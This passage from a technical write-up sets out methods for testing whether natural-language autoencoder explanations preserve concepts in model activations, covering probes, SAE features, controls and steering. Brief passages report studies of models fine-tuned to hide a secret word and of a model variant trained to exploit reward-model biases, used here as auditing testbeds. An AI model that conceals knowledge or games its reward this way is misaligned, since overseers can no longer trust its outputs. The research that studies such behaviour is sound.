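A word that appears in the input may be missing from the activation at a later position. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026), a single-author preprint from July, controls for this with synthetic stories. Each story fills five slots in a template: a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. Dingeto trained small eight-layer models on 120,000 of these stories and took activations from layer 4 at a fixed sentence partway through. The name appears both before and after that sentence, so retaining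 it helps the model predict the later text. The place and object appear only before it, so the model doesn't need to retain them. The activity and ending appear only after it. They are ideal negatives because the model reads from left to right, so the activation can't contain them.

In one run, Dingeto fitted a linear probe for each slot and tested the probes on 400 new stories. For 63% of the names, places and objects, the probe's confidence stayed below 90%, even though the model had already read all of these words. This shows that a tester can't assume an activation contains a word just because the input does, although low confidence doesn't prove that the word is absent from the activation.

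The tester can also add the concept to the activation directly. Bazzani and Mossing made vectors for 58 concepts from contrasting examples and added them to Qwen3-8B's activations at layer 12. They knew exactly which vector they had added, where, and at what strength, but the NLA still named the concept more reliably from layer 12 or 18 than from layer 24, the layer it was trained on. Adding the vector to $h$ at the layer under test guarantees that the vector is present. However, the vector may not represent "doctor" in the model, and the altered activation may not resemble one the model would produce by itself.

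Finally, one can train a secret word into the target model. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models to hint at a secret word without saying it. They made three versions of each model, one for each of the words moon, ship and snow, and ran all three on identical text that contained none of the words. Explanations named a version's own word at 12–25% of positions and another version's word at no more than 2.8%. Because the text was the same, the difference must have come from the activations.

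This is strong evidence that some of the activations contain the word, but it doesn't show which. At the other 75–88% of positions, either the explanation may have left the word out or the activation may not have contained it. Bazzani and Mossing found that explanations of models like these mention the word far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else. For six of the secret words, an earlier layer also worked better than layer 24. An earlier layer worked better too for the Haiku 3.5 variant that Anthropic trained to exploit reward-model biases. Explanations from an NLA trained on activations from just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward models, while those from NLAs trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model did not.

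To remove some of what the text contributes, a tester can subtract the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's activation on the same text. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina et al., 2026) reports that when an NLA was given these differences, its explanations revealed the secret word for most of the fine-tuned models.

Training a model on a secret shows that it has learned the concept, and a label on a text shows that the concept could be inferred from the text. The tester still needs a concept reader to show that the activation at a particular layer and position contains the concept.

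### Probes, averages and SAE features

A difference-of-means reader is simpler than a linear probe. It averages the positive and the negative activations separately and uses the arrow between the two averages as the concept's direction:

$$d = \bar h_{+} - \bar h_{-}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = d \cdot h$$

The tester then picks a threshold for the score. This method only has to estimate two averages, so it is less prone than a probe to fitting accidental patterns in the training texts. But the direction $d$ includes everything that differs on average between the two groups. If the doctors in the positive set also write longer messages, length becomes part of $d$. A probe can learn to discount length if the training texts include some doctors who write short messages and some patients who write long ones.

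SAE features have done worse than probes as detectors. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) compared the two on artificial activations whose true features were known. It used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a detector misses cases or raises false alarms. Linear probes averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that the advantages earlier work had reported for SAE-based probes disappeared against stronger baselines. SAE features also performed poorly when the test texts differed from the training texts.

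Rare concepts need particular care, because an SAE could easily have no feature for a concept like "the user is a doctor", even if it reconstructs activations well. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations with 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. They then trained four kinds of SAE, giving each the correct number of features and the correct number active at once. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

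Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real activations while holding some of the SAEs' parts at or near random values. Detecting a concept with the best single feature gave an average accuracy of 0.69 for these SAEs and 0.72 for normal ones. The researchers suggest that when an SAE has tens of thousands of features, a few will match almost any concept by chance. A tester who searches an SAE for a "doctor" feature should therefore choose it on one set of texts and measure its accuracy on another.

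The feature's name isn't enough either, because a feature called "doctors" might also respond to hospitals. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *SAEVerbalizer* that such names vary substantially in reliability, and they filtered the names before using them as training data.

In Anthropic's own comparison, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether SAE features supported the claims in NLA explanations, and generally found "strong agreement". They add that this is hard to measure precisely, because the explanations often make more specific claims than the broad concepts that SAE features tend to capture. A feature for medicine would support "the user is an anaesthetist" and "the user is a nurse" equally well. In the same evaluation, many of the explanations' specific claims about the text were false. The agreement is therefore good evidence that explanations get the general subject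 right, but little evidence about whether a particular fact is in the activation.

A linear probe or a difference of means is usually the best main method for reading a chosen concept from an activation. An SAE feature can serve as a second check, since it doesn't depend on how the tester built the two sets of texts.

### Checking that the reader detects the concept

A reader's accuracy is meaningful only on texts that it didn't train on and that are properly separate from those it did. Dingeto found a similar overlap problem in a control that scored a probe's predictions against the wrong activation. The score should have been at chance, but it was higher, at 0.163, because the "wrong" activation was the next one in the dataset, which often came from the same document and contained the same facts. Using activations from much further away brought the score down to chance. A survival test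 should therefore keep each whole conversation, and both halves of each pair, on the same side of the train-test split.

High accuracy can also come from the probe memorising its examples. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed training the same kind of probe on random labels as a comparison. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) illustrates the problem with parts of speech. A probe could learn that the word "walk" goes with the label "verb" without detecting anything about grammar. The control task gives each word a random part of speech and keeps it the same wherever the word appears. A probe that merely memorises words will then do well on both tasks. The difference between the two accuracies is called selectivity:

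$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on control labels}$$

*Refit the Probe* (2026) gives an example of a good result. On a task about whether a count is odd or even, probes trained on the real labels were at least 99.97% accurate, while probes trained on shuffled labels were between 49.8% and 50.2% accurate.

Low selectivity is harder to interpret because accuracy on the control labels depends on the activations as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise. Activations that clearly identify each word make memorising easier. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially when a random model replaced the language model.

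Random labels also don't control for clues that correlate with the real labels. If the doctors in the sample say "ward" more often than everyone else, a probe for "ward" will have high selectivity as a doctor probe. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model saw benchmark questions in training, therefore adds a second control, the strongest classifier it can build from surface differences between the two sets of texts. If a simple word-counting classifier identifies the doctors as accurately as the probe, the probe may only be detecting vocabulary. One remedy is to train the probe on some clues, such as ward rounds, and test it on others, such as prescribing habits.

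The reader also has to respond to the particular activation it is given. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) tests this by keeping a list of candidate concepts fixed and swapping in a different activation. If the ranking of the candidates stays the same, the reader isn't using the activation. The reader also has to work at a single position. *AxBench* takes the highest score over all the tokens in a text, which is reasonable for deciding whether the text contains a concept. But if a survival test uses an explanation of the activation at token 80, a high score at token 12 doesn't show that this activation contains the concept.

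### When the concept is made of simpler ones

A good detector can still find a concept that the model doesn't represent as such. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) gives the example of a model with one direction for "red" and another for "triangle". Suppose a probe adds the two together, with each counting as 1 when present:

| | Square | Triangle |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0 | 1 |
| Red | 1 | 2 |

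A threshold of 1.5 picks out red triangles perfectly, so the probe seems to have found a "red triangle" concept. Adding red squares and blue triangles to the negative set doesn't change this, since both score 1.

Comparing average activations can help show whether the model represents a combination as more than the sum of its parts. If the model only adds the color and shape directions, changing a square to a triangle shifts the average activation by the same amount whether the shape is red or blue. A clear difference between the two shifts would suggest that the model represents the combination in some further way. For the doctor, the simpler parts might be "medical topic" and "writes like a professional". Nurses and pharmacists are useful negatives because they share both.

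More powerful probes make this problem worse because they can compute the concept themselves. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* gives the hypothetical example of using GPT-3 as a probe on the embeddings of the input tokens. This probe could detect almost anything about the text, whether or not the target model had computed it.

A probe also can't show that the model uses the concept. Dingeto trained models to keep certain content easy for probes to decode. The probes found it, but patching the activation that contained it barely changed the models' behaviour. *Refit the Probe* warns that deleting a single direction, such as the probe's, doesn't test whether the model needs the concept. If the model also stores the concept along other directions, its behaviour could stay the same even though it relies on the concept. A survival test is still possible because it only needs the concept to be in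 $h$.

### What a negative result means

Dingeto's results for a real model show that negative results are hard to interpret. The preprint examines layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, the layer that a released NLA describes. After correction for chance, a linear probe recovered specific facts from the text about 6% of the time and the text's gist about 18% of the time. Giving the probe the average of many activations from a text raised its score for gist to about 50%. The score for specific facts was about the same at every layer from 16 to 27 and at every position. Dingeto concludes that the specific facts missing from the NLA's explanations are largely missing from the activation too.

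The evidence for a gap between gist and detail seems good, at least for this model. The evidence for absence is weaker, and one of Dingeto's experiments shows why. It used the model's output head, the final step that turns the last activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Applying this step to earlier layers is called the logit lens. Dingeto took 316 false claims from explanations where the correct value was a single token, and checked how often that token was among the 50 highest-scoring ones.

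| | Output head | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Layer the NLA describes | 0.6% | 4.7% |
| Layer 27 | 10.1% | 6.0% |

At layer 27, the output head found some facts that the probe had missed in the same activations, so the probe can miss facts that are present. It is still unclear whether the activation at the NLA's own layer contained these facts. They might have been there in a form that neither method could detect, or later layers might have retrieved them from earlier positions in the text. Around 90% of the missed facts stayed out of the top 50 at every layer tested, so the output head recovers only a small part of what the probe misses.

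A probe may miss a concept because it had too few examples or because the test texts express the concept differently from the training texts. The model may also store the concept nonlinearly, or at another layer or position. *Excess Separability* summarises the field's consensus that a negative result shows only that the property isn't linearly decodable at the chosen point, which is weak evidence of absence.

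A tester can strengthen the evidence from a negative result by training a small nonlinear probe alongside the linear one, as *Refit the Probe* did. In one of its transformer models, the nonlinear probe scored 0.969 and the linear probe 0.961, so the linear probe missed very little that the nonlinear one could detect. Another way is to run the same procedure on a concept that is known to be present and is about as specific and as common as the one under test. If the probe detects a planted "the user is a lawyer" 95% of the time but never detects "the user is a doctor", the activation probably doesn't contain the doctor concept in any similar form. If the probe also misses the lawyer concept, the negative result is very weak evidence that the doctor concept is absent.

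### Correcting for the reader's mistakes

Even a good reader makes errors, and these change the rate at which a concept seems to be present. Sensitivity, $s$, is the share of activations with the concept that the reader flags. Specificity, $c$, is the share of activations without it that the reader correctly leaves alone. If the true rate is $\pi$, the observed rate $p$ is the sum of the correct flags and the false alarms:

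$$p = s\,\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)$$

Solving for the true rate gives

$$\pi = \frac{p + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

Suppose the reader has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.9 and flags 40% of activations. Then

$$\pi = \frac{0.4 + 0.9 - 1}{0.9 + 0.9 - 1} = \frac{0.3}{0.8} = 37.5\%$$

Out of 1,000 activations, about 375 contain the concept. The reader flags about 338 of them, along with about 62 of the other 625, for a total of 400. The corrected rate is close to the observed one only because missed activations and false flags nearly cancel out. The correction also depends on good estimates of $s$ and $c$. For example, if the specificity were really 0.85, the true rate would be 33.3%.

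The formula corrects the overall rate, but it can't identify which activations are the 62 false alarms. These make up about 16% of the activations that the tester would count as containing the concept. If their explanations correctly leave out a doctor, the test will wrongly record the concept as lost 62 times.

False positives can ruin a test of a rare concept. Suppose 10 of 1,000 activations contain the concept "doctor", and a reader flags 90% of those and 10% of the rest. It will flag about 9 activations that contain the concept and 99 that don't, so more than nine in ten of its flags will be wrong. Raising the threshold helps, because missing some activations that contain the concept does less harm here than including many that don't. But the concept is clearest in the activations that pass a stricter threshold, which probably also makes it easiest to put into words. The survival rate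 may therefore look better than it would across all activations that contain the concept.

The source of the labels also affects the corrected figure. Suppose the tester measures sensitivity using texts by doctors, and some of the activations from those texts don't contain the concept. The reader will correctly answer "no" for these, but each one will count as a miss. The corrected figure then estimates how many of the texts are by doctors, which may be well above the number of activations that contain the concept. The tester can avoid this problem by adding a known vector at the layer under test, because they then know which activations received it. However, the reader's accuracy may differ between planted and natural concepts, so it is worth measuring both.

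## Looking for the concept in the reconstructed activation

Once a reader can find "the user is a doctor" in $h$, the tester can look for the same concept in $\hat h$. The procedure has five steps:

1. Take activations from texts with the concept and texts without it, leaving out any text that the reader trained on.
2. Sample several explanations of each activation from the verbalizer.
3. Run each explanation through the reconstructor separately.
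4. Scale $h$ and every $\hat h$ to the same length and score them all with the same reader.
5. Compare how well the scores separate the two groups of texts before and after the round trip.

One explanation per activation is too few, because the verbalizer samples its text at random. Blasi Núñez and colleagues draw four, and report both the share of all explanations that contain a target word and the share of activations for which at least one of the four does. The two figures can differ widely. If a single explanation leads to recovery 30% of the time, at least one of four independent explanations will do so 76% of the time. A 5% false alarm rate likewise rises to 19%. The rate for single explanations is better to report, since it doesn't depend on how many the tester drew.

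Four explanations of the same activation are also not independent evidence, so error bars should come from resampling whole conversations. Otherwise they will be too narrow.

### Keeping the old reader or fitting a new one

The tester can keep the probe trained on original activations or fit a new one to reconstructions. The original probe tests whether $\hat h$ contains the concept in the form it takes in the target model, at least as far as the probe's direction captures that form. A new probe tests whether anything in $\hat h$ distinguishes doctors from other people. This is close to Dingeto's definition of "decodable" content as content that a freshly fitted linear probe can read.

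The new probe can separate the groups using something other than the concept. If explanations of doctors' activations mention dosages more often, the reconstructions will reflect that, and the new probe can learn the difference. It can also learn a private code. So if the new probe succeeds where the old one fails, something correlated with the concept survived, but the concept itself may not have. The main result should usually come from the old probe. The new probe is most useful when it fails, because if it had plenty of training examples and still can't separate the groups, $\hat h$ probably retains little information about the concept.

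If we keep the old reader, some harmless differences between $h$ and $\hat h$ look like the loss of a concept. The most obvious is a difference in length. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every activation to length 1 in training, so explanations aren't rewarded for describing the original length. Suppose the raw activations have a length of about 100, and a probe's weighted sum $w \cdot h$ is 6 for doctors and 2 for everyone else. With an offset of −4, the final scores are +2 and −2. A reconstruction with exactly the right direction but length 1 has a weighted sum of 0.06 or 0.02, so its final score is −3.94 or −3.98, and the probe classifies everyone as a non-doctor.

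Fitting the probe to activations scaled to length 1 solves this. Rescaling each $\hat h$ to the length of its $h$ also works, but it restores information that was never in the text. If doctors' activations are longer than other people's, some of the apparent recovery will come from the rescaling.

Shrinkage towards the mean is harder to remove. Training on squared error pushes the reconstructor towards the average of the activations that fit an explanation, so a vague explanation gives a reconstruction close to the overall average. Suppose the probe scores doctors at +1 and everyone else at −1, with a threshold of 0, and one activation in ten comes from a doctor. The average score is −0.8. If reconstruction moves every score 60% of the way to that average, doctors score −0.08 and everyone else scores −0.88. Doctors now fall below the threshold, so the probe's recovery rate is zero, even though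 its scores still separate the two groups perfectly.

Scaling $\hat h$ back to length 1 reverses little of this. For an ideal reconstructor with an FVE of 0.75 in a layer like the Gemma 4 one, the scaling would lengthen the average by only about 9%.

The tester can choose a new threshold on a separate set of reconstructions so that the probe raises false alarms as often on $\hat h$ as it did on $h$. This is necessary for the recovery and survival rates, which depend on a yes or a no for each activation. A measure without a threshold is simpler for comparing $h$ with $\hat h$ overall.

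### Retained accuracy

That measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen activation with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen activation without it, counting ties as half:

$$\text{AUC} = P(s_+ > s_-) + \tfrac12 P(s_+ = s_-)$$

If two doctors score 0.9 and 0.4 and two other users score 0.5 and 0.1, the doctor scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a doctor and another user, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so moving them all down or squeezing them together, as in the example above, doesn't change it.

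Retained accuracy compares the AUC before and after the round trip, relative to a control:

$$\text{retained accuracy} = \frac{\text{AUC}(\hat h) - \text{control}}{\text{AUC}(h) - \text{control}}$$

Suppose the reader has an AUC of 0.95 on $h$, 0.70 on $\hat h$ and 0.50 on the control. Then

$$\frac{0.70 - 0.50}{0.95 - 0.50} = \frac{0.20}{0.45} \approx 0.44$$

The reconstructions keep 44% of the reader's advantage over the control, but that figure doesn't measure how much information they keep. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, the two averages are 2.3 standard deviations apart at an AUC of 0.95 and 0.74 apart at an AUC of 0.70. By that measure, the reconstructions keep only about a third of the separation.

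The ratio can also be noisy. With 100 activations in each group, an AUC of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.04, which alone makes the retained accuracy uncertain by about 0.08. If the reader barely works on $h$, with an AUC of 0.56, the same error makes the retained accuracy uncertain by about 0.6, which is too much for the result to be useful.

Chalnev's *Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles* suggests how much the figure might vary between concepts. It compares the accuracy of a linear probe on the original activation with GPT-5's accuracy on the same yes-or-no question. GPT-5 answered using the description and weights showing which of the description's tokens the reconstructor relied on most. The last column applies the formula above to those accuracies, with 50% as the control.

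| Question about the text | Probe on $h$ | GPT-5 reading $z$ | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it about sports? | 94.2% | 91.5% | 0.94 |
| Is it in the past tense? | 97.5% | 94.5% | 0.94 |
| Singular or plural? | 96.2% | 88.5% | 0.83 |
| Is the sentiment positive? | 88.5% | 72.5% | 0.58 |
| Which gender is the person described? | 81.0% | 61.3% | 0.36 |
| Which language is it in? | 99.5% | 50.7% | 0.01 |

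The same system, with an average cosine of around 0.8, keeps nearly everything about one concept and nothing about another. These figures measure what a reader can learn from the text, so they are closer to testing whether the text states a concept than whether the concept can be recovered from the reconstructed activation. Running the probe on Chalnev's reconstructions would complete the test, and might give higher figures for gender or language if the reconstructor used clues that GPT-5 missed.

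The figures also come from activations at the last token. When Chalnev averaged over all positions, the share kept for the singular-plural distinction fell from 0.83 to 0.29, so a result for one way of taking activations from a text may not hold for another.

### Choosing the control

The usual control is a mismatched explanation. The tester reconstructs an activation from the explanation of a different one, but keeps the original label. Dingeto similarly sets a chance level for whole vectors, using the average cosine between reconstructions and activations they don't belong to. If the tester draws the mismatched explanations at random from other documents, they contain no information about the label, and the AUC should be close to 0.5. A higher AUC points to a mistake such as overlapping data.

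Random mismatches are an easy test, though, because an explanation can beat one just by getting the topic right. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, true explanations beat every random mismatch, but they beat fluent alternatives less than two thirds of the time, even when those alternatives contained two or four false claims.

A better control uses a mismatched explanation from a conversation on the same topic. For a doctor asking about ibuprofen, the tester would use the explanation of another medical conversation, whether or not a doctor wrote it. If doctors' conversations are medical more often than other people's, this control might have an AUC of 0.60, because topic alone is a clue to who is a doctor. The retained accuracy in the example then falls from 0.44 to 0.10/0.35, or 0.29. The lower figure is more relevant to whether the NLA preserves the concept "doctor"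 and not only the topic "medicine".

An even stricter test uses pairs of texts that differ only in the concept. With the two messages about the patient in bed four, one from a doctor and one from the patient's child, the tester counts how often the reconstruction of the doctor's message scores higher. Both messages have the same topic, so topic can't explain a difference in scores. The verbalizer's randomness can produce a difference by itself, so comparing the gap between the two messages with the gap between two explanations of the same message is a useful check.

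Replacing $\hat h$ with the mean activation gives a baseline for an explanation that carries no information. All the probe scores are then equal, so the AUC is exactly 0.5. With a threshold, however, the probe will flag either all the activations or none of them. If it flags them all, even an empty explanation would get a recovery rate of 100%.

The tester can also remove the concept's own words. Suppose an explanation reads "a physician on a ward round is checking the maximum dose before prescribing". The tester deletes "a physician", reconstructs the vector again and scores it. If the reader still detects a doctor, the rest of the text was enough to restore the concept. Any deletion can disturb the reconstructor, so the tester should also score a version with the same number of unrelated words deleted instead. Measuring how these edits change the whole reconstruction is a separate test,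 because the total error can rise while the doctor score stays the same.

These controls are all meant to fail, so the tester also needs one that should succeed, such as a planted concept. Bazzani and Mossing injected concept vectors at several strengths, defined as multiples of the layer's median activation length, and checked whether the explanations named the concept. A tester could inject concepts the same way and run the reader on $\hat h$. If the reader's score doesn't rise even at high strengths, the round trip or the reader is failing on a concept that is certainly in the original activation.

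### How a concept can return without anyone stating it

The tendency to return an average also explains how a reconstruction can contain a doctor that the text never mentions. Let $u$ be the concept's direction. Suppose doctors' activations average $a_1$ along it and everyone else's average $a_0$. If the explanation gives no other clue to the score, the average activation that fits $z$ lies at

$$u \cdot \mu(z) = a_0 + P(\text{doctor} \mid z)\,(a_1 - a_0)$$

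Suppose 80% of the training activations that fit "ward round, prescribing decision" came from doctors. An ideal reconstructor will then place every such activation 80% of the way from "not a doctor" to "doctor". A probe with its threshold halfway between the two will classify them all as "doctor", including the activation from a nurse who prescribes. Because most people in these conversations are doctors, the recovery rate will still look excellent.

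The best way to detect this is to include cases where the correlation breaks, such as nurses and pharmacists on the ward, and report their scores separately. If their reconstructed activations score as high for the doctor concept as the doctors' do, the NLA has preserved the ward setting, and the reconstructor has added the doctor concept because it usually occurs with that setting.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues faced the same difficulty with word analogies. They took activations for three words, computed something like "king" minus "man" plus "woman", and had the NLA explain the result. Across four models, the explanations named the fourth word, here "queen", 80–87% of the time. Because "woman" alone might suggest "queen", they also ran the NLA on the third word's activation and kept only the analogies for which it never named the fourth word. Explanations of the combined vector still named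 the fourth word 77–82% of the time. Association therefore accounts for little of the result at the position of the word itself. At later positions, this held only for the largest model.

To copy this control, a tester can first take ward scenes with no doctor in them and check how often "doctor" appears in the explanations and how often the reader finds a doctor in the reconstructed activations.

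A more general method is the encoding probe, which Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, describe as an ordinary probe in reverse. It predicts the activation from a list of known features, using ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. The researchers then remove one group of features, fit the regression again and measure how much worse the prediction gets:

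$$\text{contribution of } c = \text{UV}(\text{all features except } c) - \text{UV}(\text{all features})$$

Unexplained variance (UV) is the share of the variation in the activations that the regression doesn't account for. The regression includes correlated features together, so a feature's contribution is only the variation that the others can't account for.

Shen and colleagues (EMNLP, October 2026) show that a concept can be easy to detect and still account for very little of an activation. In the speech model wav2vec2, a normal probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. Yet removing the features for speech sounds hurt the predictions of the encoding probe, which predicts activations from features, more than removing the speaker's identity did. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to identify speakers, its top layers were almost entirely about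 the speaker. A normal probe could still detect speech sounds there, but they contributed almost nothing to the activations.

One experiment tested whether grammar was detectable in BERT, an older text model, only because particular words tend to have particular grammatical roles. Removing grammatical features from a regression that also included word meanings made its predictions worse, so grammar contributed information beyond word meaning.

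In a survival test, one could fit an encoding probe to $h$ and another to $\hat h$, with features for medical topic, professional style, message length and whether the user is a doctor. If the doctor label improves the prediction of $h$ beyond what the other features explain, but adds nothing for $\hat h$, any sign of a doctor in the reconstruction probably comes from topic and style. Shen and colleagues didn't test this use, and it would have the limits they acknowledge. The regression is linear, can control only for features that someone thought to include, and shows statistical association without showing what the model does with a feature.

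### Reading concepts that have no labelled examples

Some concepts are too specific for a probe, which needs hundreds of labelled texts. Nobody has that many by anaesthetists, for example. Concept Lens, the method in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, builds a direction for a concept from its name alone. It extends J-lens, an earlier method that ranks vocabulary tokens by how strongly an activation pushes the model's later states towards each one. J-lens can find "black" in an activation but can't distinguish "black hole" from "black coffee".

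Concept Lens works in two stages. In the first, the model completes the top-ranked tokens into whole phrases, which become the candidates. In the second, the method puts each candidate $C$ into a prompt that tells the model to remember the concept and then gives an unrelated fact, that the capital of France is Paris. It records the activations $h_t$ during the unrelated fact, subtracts the usual activation $\mu_t$ at each position, and takes a weighted average:

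$$v_C = \sum_t \alpha_t\,\bigl(h_t(C) - \mu_t\bigr)$$

The sentence about Paris is always the same, so what remains after the subtraction should come mostly from the concept. The method then converts $v_C$ to the layer under study and ranks the candidates by how closely their directions match the activation's.

The researchers checked these directions on 500 held-out words, each a single token in all five of their models, so J-lens already provides a direction for each word. They split each word in two, for example "airport" into "air" and "port", built $v_C$ from the pieces and looked for the closest of the 500 known directions. The closest direction belonged to the original word 98.0–99.8% of the time, compared with at most 66.8% when they used only the first piece or the average of the two. This is good evidence that $v_C$ represents the whole word, though J-lens is the standard of comparison,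 so any fault in J-lens would go unnoticed. The test also covers only single words, and a whole statement such as "The user is a doctor" is a harder case.

The method's biggest weakness is that its candidates often omit the right concept. This matters less in a survival test, because the tester already knows which concept to look for. In 2,400 puzzles that hint at a concept without naming it, the full method ranked the right concept in the top ten 23–62% of the time, depending on the model and the lens. When the researchers added the right concept to the candidates, the figure rose to 80–99%. The higher range is the relevant one for a survival test, but it may be too optimistic, because a puzzle counted as solved if the concept reached the top ten at any of several layers, and a survival test uses only one.

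To use Concept Lens as a concept reader, the tester would fix a list of candidates and rank them once against $h$ and once against $\hat h$. The ranking ignores the length of the activation, so it avoids the problem with vectors of length 1. It could also show lost detail that a probe for "doctor" would miss. If "anaesthetist" ranks third in $h$ but 300th in $\hat h$, while "doctor" stays near the top, the explanation has preserved the profession but lost the speciality.

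### Steering with an edited explanation

A probe can find a concept in $\hat h$ that the target model would make no use of. Testing for use means putting something from the reconstruction into the running model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do this by editing an explanation $z$ to get $z'$, reconstructing both and taking the difference:

$$\Delta = \hat h(z') - \hat h(z)$$

They then add this difference to the original activation:

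$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the size of the push relative to the activation's length. Subtracting one reconstruction from the other cancels any errors they share, so steering can work even if $\hat h$ is a poor copy of $h$.

In the rabbit couplet, where the edit to "mouse" worked about half the time, the researchers added $\Delta$ only at the line break. The "rabbit" endings disappeared once $\alpha$ reached 0.5, which makes the added vector half as long as the activation itself. A change this large also made the completions somewhat worse. Fewer than 80% ended in "mouse" or "house", and some were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

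The difference $\Delta$ both removes the rabbit and adds the mouse, and the Concept Lens experiments suggest that both parts matter. The experiments used pairs of puzzles with different hidden concepts and aimed to switch the model's answer from one to the other. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the old concept's direction and adding the new one moved the new answer into the top ten and the old one out of it in 38% of trials. Adding the new direction alone did so in 22% of trials, and removing the old one alone did so in 2%, the same rate as random directions of the same size.

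The reward experiment, in which Opus 4.6 gave even numbers to a user who wanted an odd one, also used a random vector as a control. The researchers took the activation at the closing bracket of the tag that contained the reward rule, sampled five explanations, changed "reward" to "penalty" in each and averaged the five differences. They repeated this ten times with fresh explanations. The resulting vectors increased the share of odd numbers more than a random vector did, and every answer was still a number.

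This control rules out that any disturbance at that token would make the model lose the information about the reward. It is a fairly weak control, because a random direction in thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to everything the model uses. A vector from an unrelated edit, such as changing how the explanation describes the file format, would be a stricter comparison. The behaviour is also fragile. Whether Opus 4.6 gives even numbers depends on the size of the reward in the prompt, and the paper reports that the result doesn't seem to replicate on the public version of the model.

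A more basic limitation of steering as a survival test is that $\Delta$ depends only on the two texts. Once they are fixed, it would be the same even if $h$ had never contained the concept. Successful steering therefore shows that the reconstructor can turn "penalty" into a direction the model responds to, but not that the concept was preserved from $h$ through $z$ to $\hat h$. A useful check is to apply a "doctor" vector to activations from conversations with people who aren't doctors. If the model starts giving them exact doses too, the vector can produce the behaviour by itself, and successful steering is little evidence of what the activations from doctors' conversations contained.

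### Putting the reconstruction itself back into the model

The more direct test replaces $h$ with $\hat h$, rescaled to the length of $h$, and lets the model continue. There is little direct evidence for NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this test with the edited "mouse" explanation. It worked in Haiku 3.5 but had no effect in Opus 4.6. They don't report how much the model's predictions change when the reconstruction comes from an unedited explanation.

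Work on related methods suggests that the change could be larger than FVE implies. *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* replaced activations with either their SAE reconstructions or random points at the same distance from the original. The SAE reconstructions changed the model's next-token predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, at every layer, and shrinkage wasn't the cause. NLAs may not have the same fault, but the control is easy to copy. At an FVE of 0.75 in a layer like Gemma 4's, $\hat h$ is about 0.4 of an activation's length away from $h$, so the random points should be that far away too.

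EleutherAI's *Generating text using NL to simulate activations* examines how many active SAE features one has to identify correctly to restore a model's performance. To set a ceiling, the researchers put the SAE's own reconstructions into layer 11 of Gemma 2 9b, on 100 sequences of 64 tokens. They recorded the prediction loss and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the unmodified model's predictions, and treated these results as the best possible score.

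KL divergence is a good measure for NLAs too, because it covers the whole distribution of next tokens. *FACE* (2025), a method for extracting concepts from classifiers, includes it in training on the grounds that accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a model's predictions stay the same. The paper uses Pinsker's inequality to turn KL divergence into a limit on how far the probabilities can move:

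$$\lVert p - q \rVert_1 \le \sqrt{2\,\text{KL}}$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the two sets of probabilities, and the left side adds up the differences across all possible outputs. With a KL divergence of 0.02, the differences add up to at most 0.2.

The inequality can also show that a seemingly large effect is negligible. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) studies how a model represents the expertise of the person it is talking to, which is close to the doctor example. When activations were patched on 48 pairs, the overlap with the original five most likely tokens fell from 0.97 in the first layers to about 0.67 by layer 32. The KL divergence was around $10^{-8}$, so small that the paper leaves it out of its main comparison. If that figure is right, the probabilities moved by at most about 0.00014 in total. The tokens that changed places must therefore have been almost exactly tied, and the patching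 had practically no effect on what the model would write.

A small change in the predictions still doesn't show that a particular concept survived. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) points out that replacing a whole activation shows where something important is, but not which feature of the activation matters. The predictions might barely change because $\hat h$ has the right topic and grammar. In the doctor example, the tester should measure something that depends on the concept, such as whether the model gives an exact dose.

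One can also replace only the part of the activation that lies along the concept's direction. With $u$ as that direction, scaled to length 1, and with $\hat h$ stretched to the length of $h$,

$$h' = h + \bigl(u \cdot (\hat h - h)\bigr)\,u$$

This leaves everything else in $h$ untouched and gives the model only as much "doctor" as the reconstruction contains. The tester compares the rate of exact doses with $h$, with $h'$, and with a version set to the average non-doctor's value along $u$. Suppose these rates are 80%, 60% and 20%. The reconstruction then preserves about two thirds of $u$'s effect on the model's answers. If all three rates are 80%, the test can't measure recovery, because changing the value along $u$ doesn't affect the answers. The model may be using another copy of the concept, in a different direction or at another token, or it may not be using the concept at all.

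## Editing one claim and measuring the change in reconstruction

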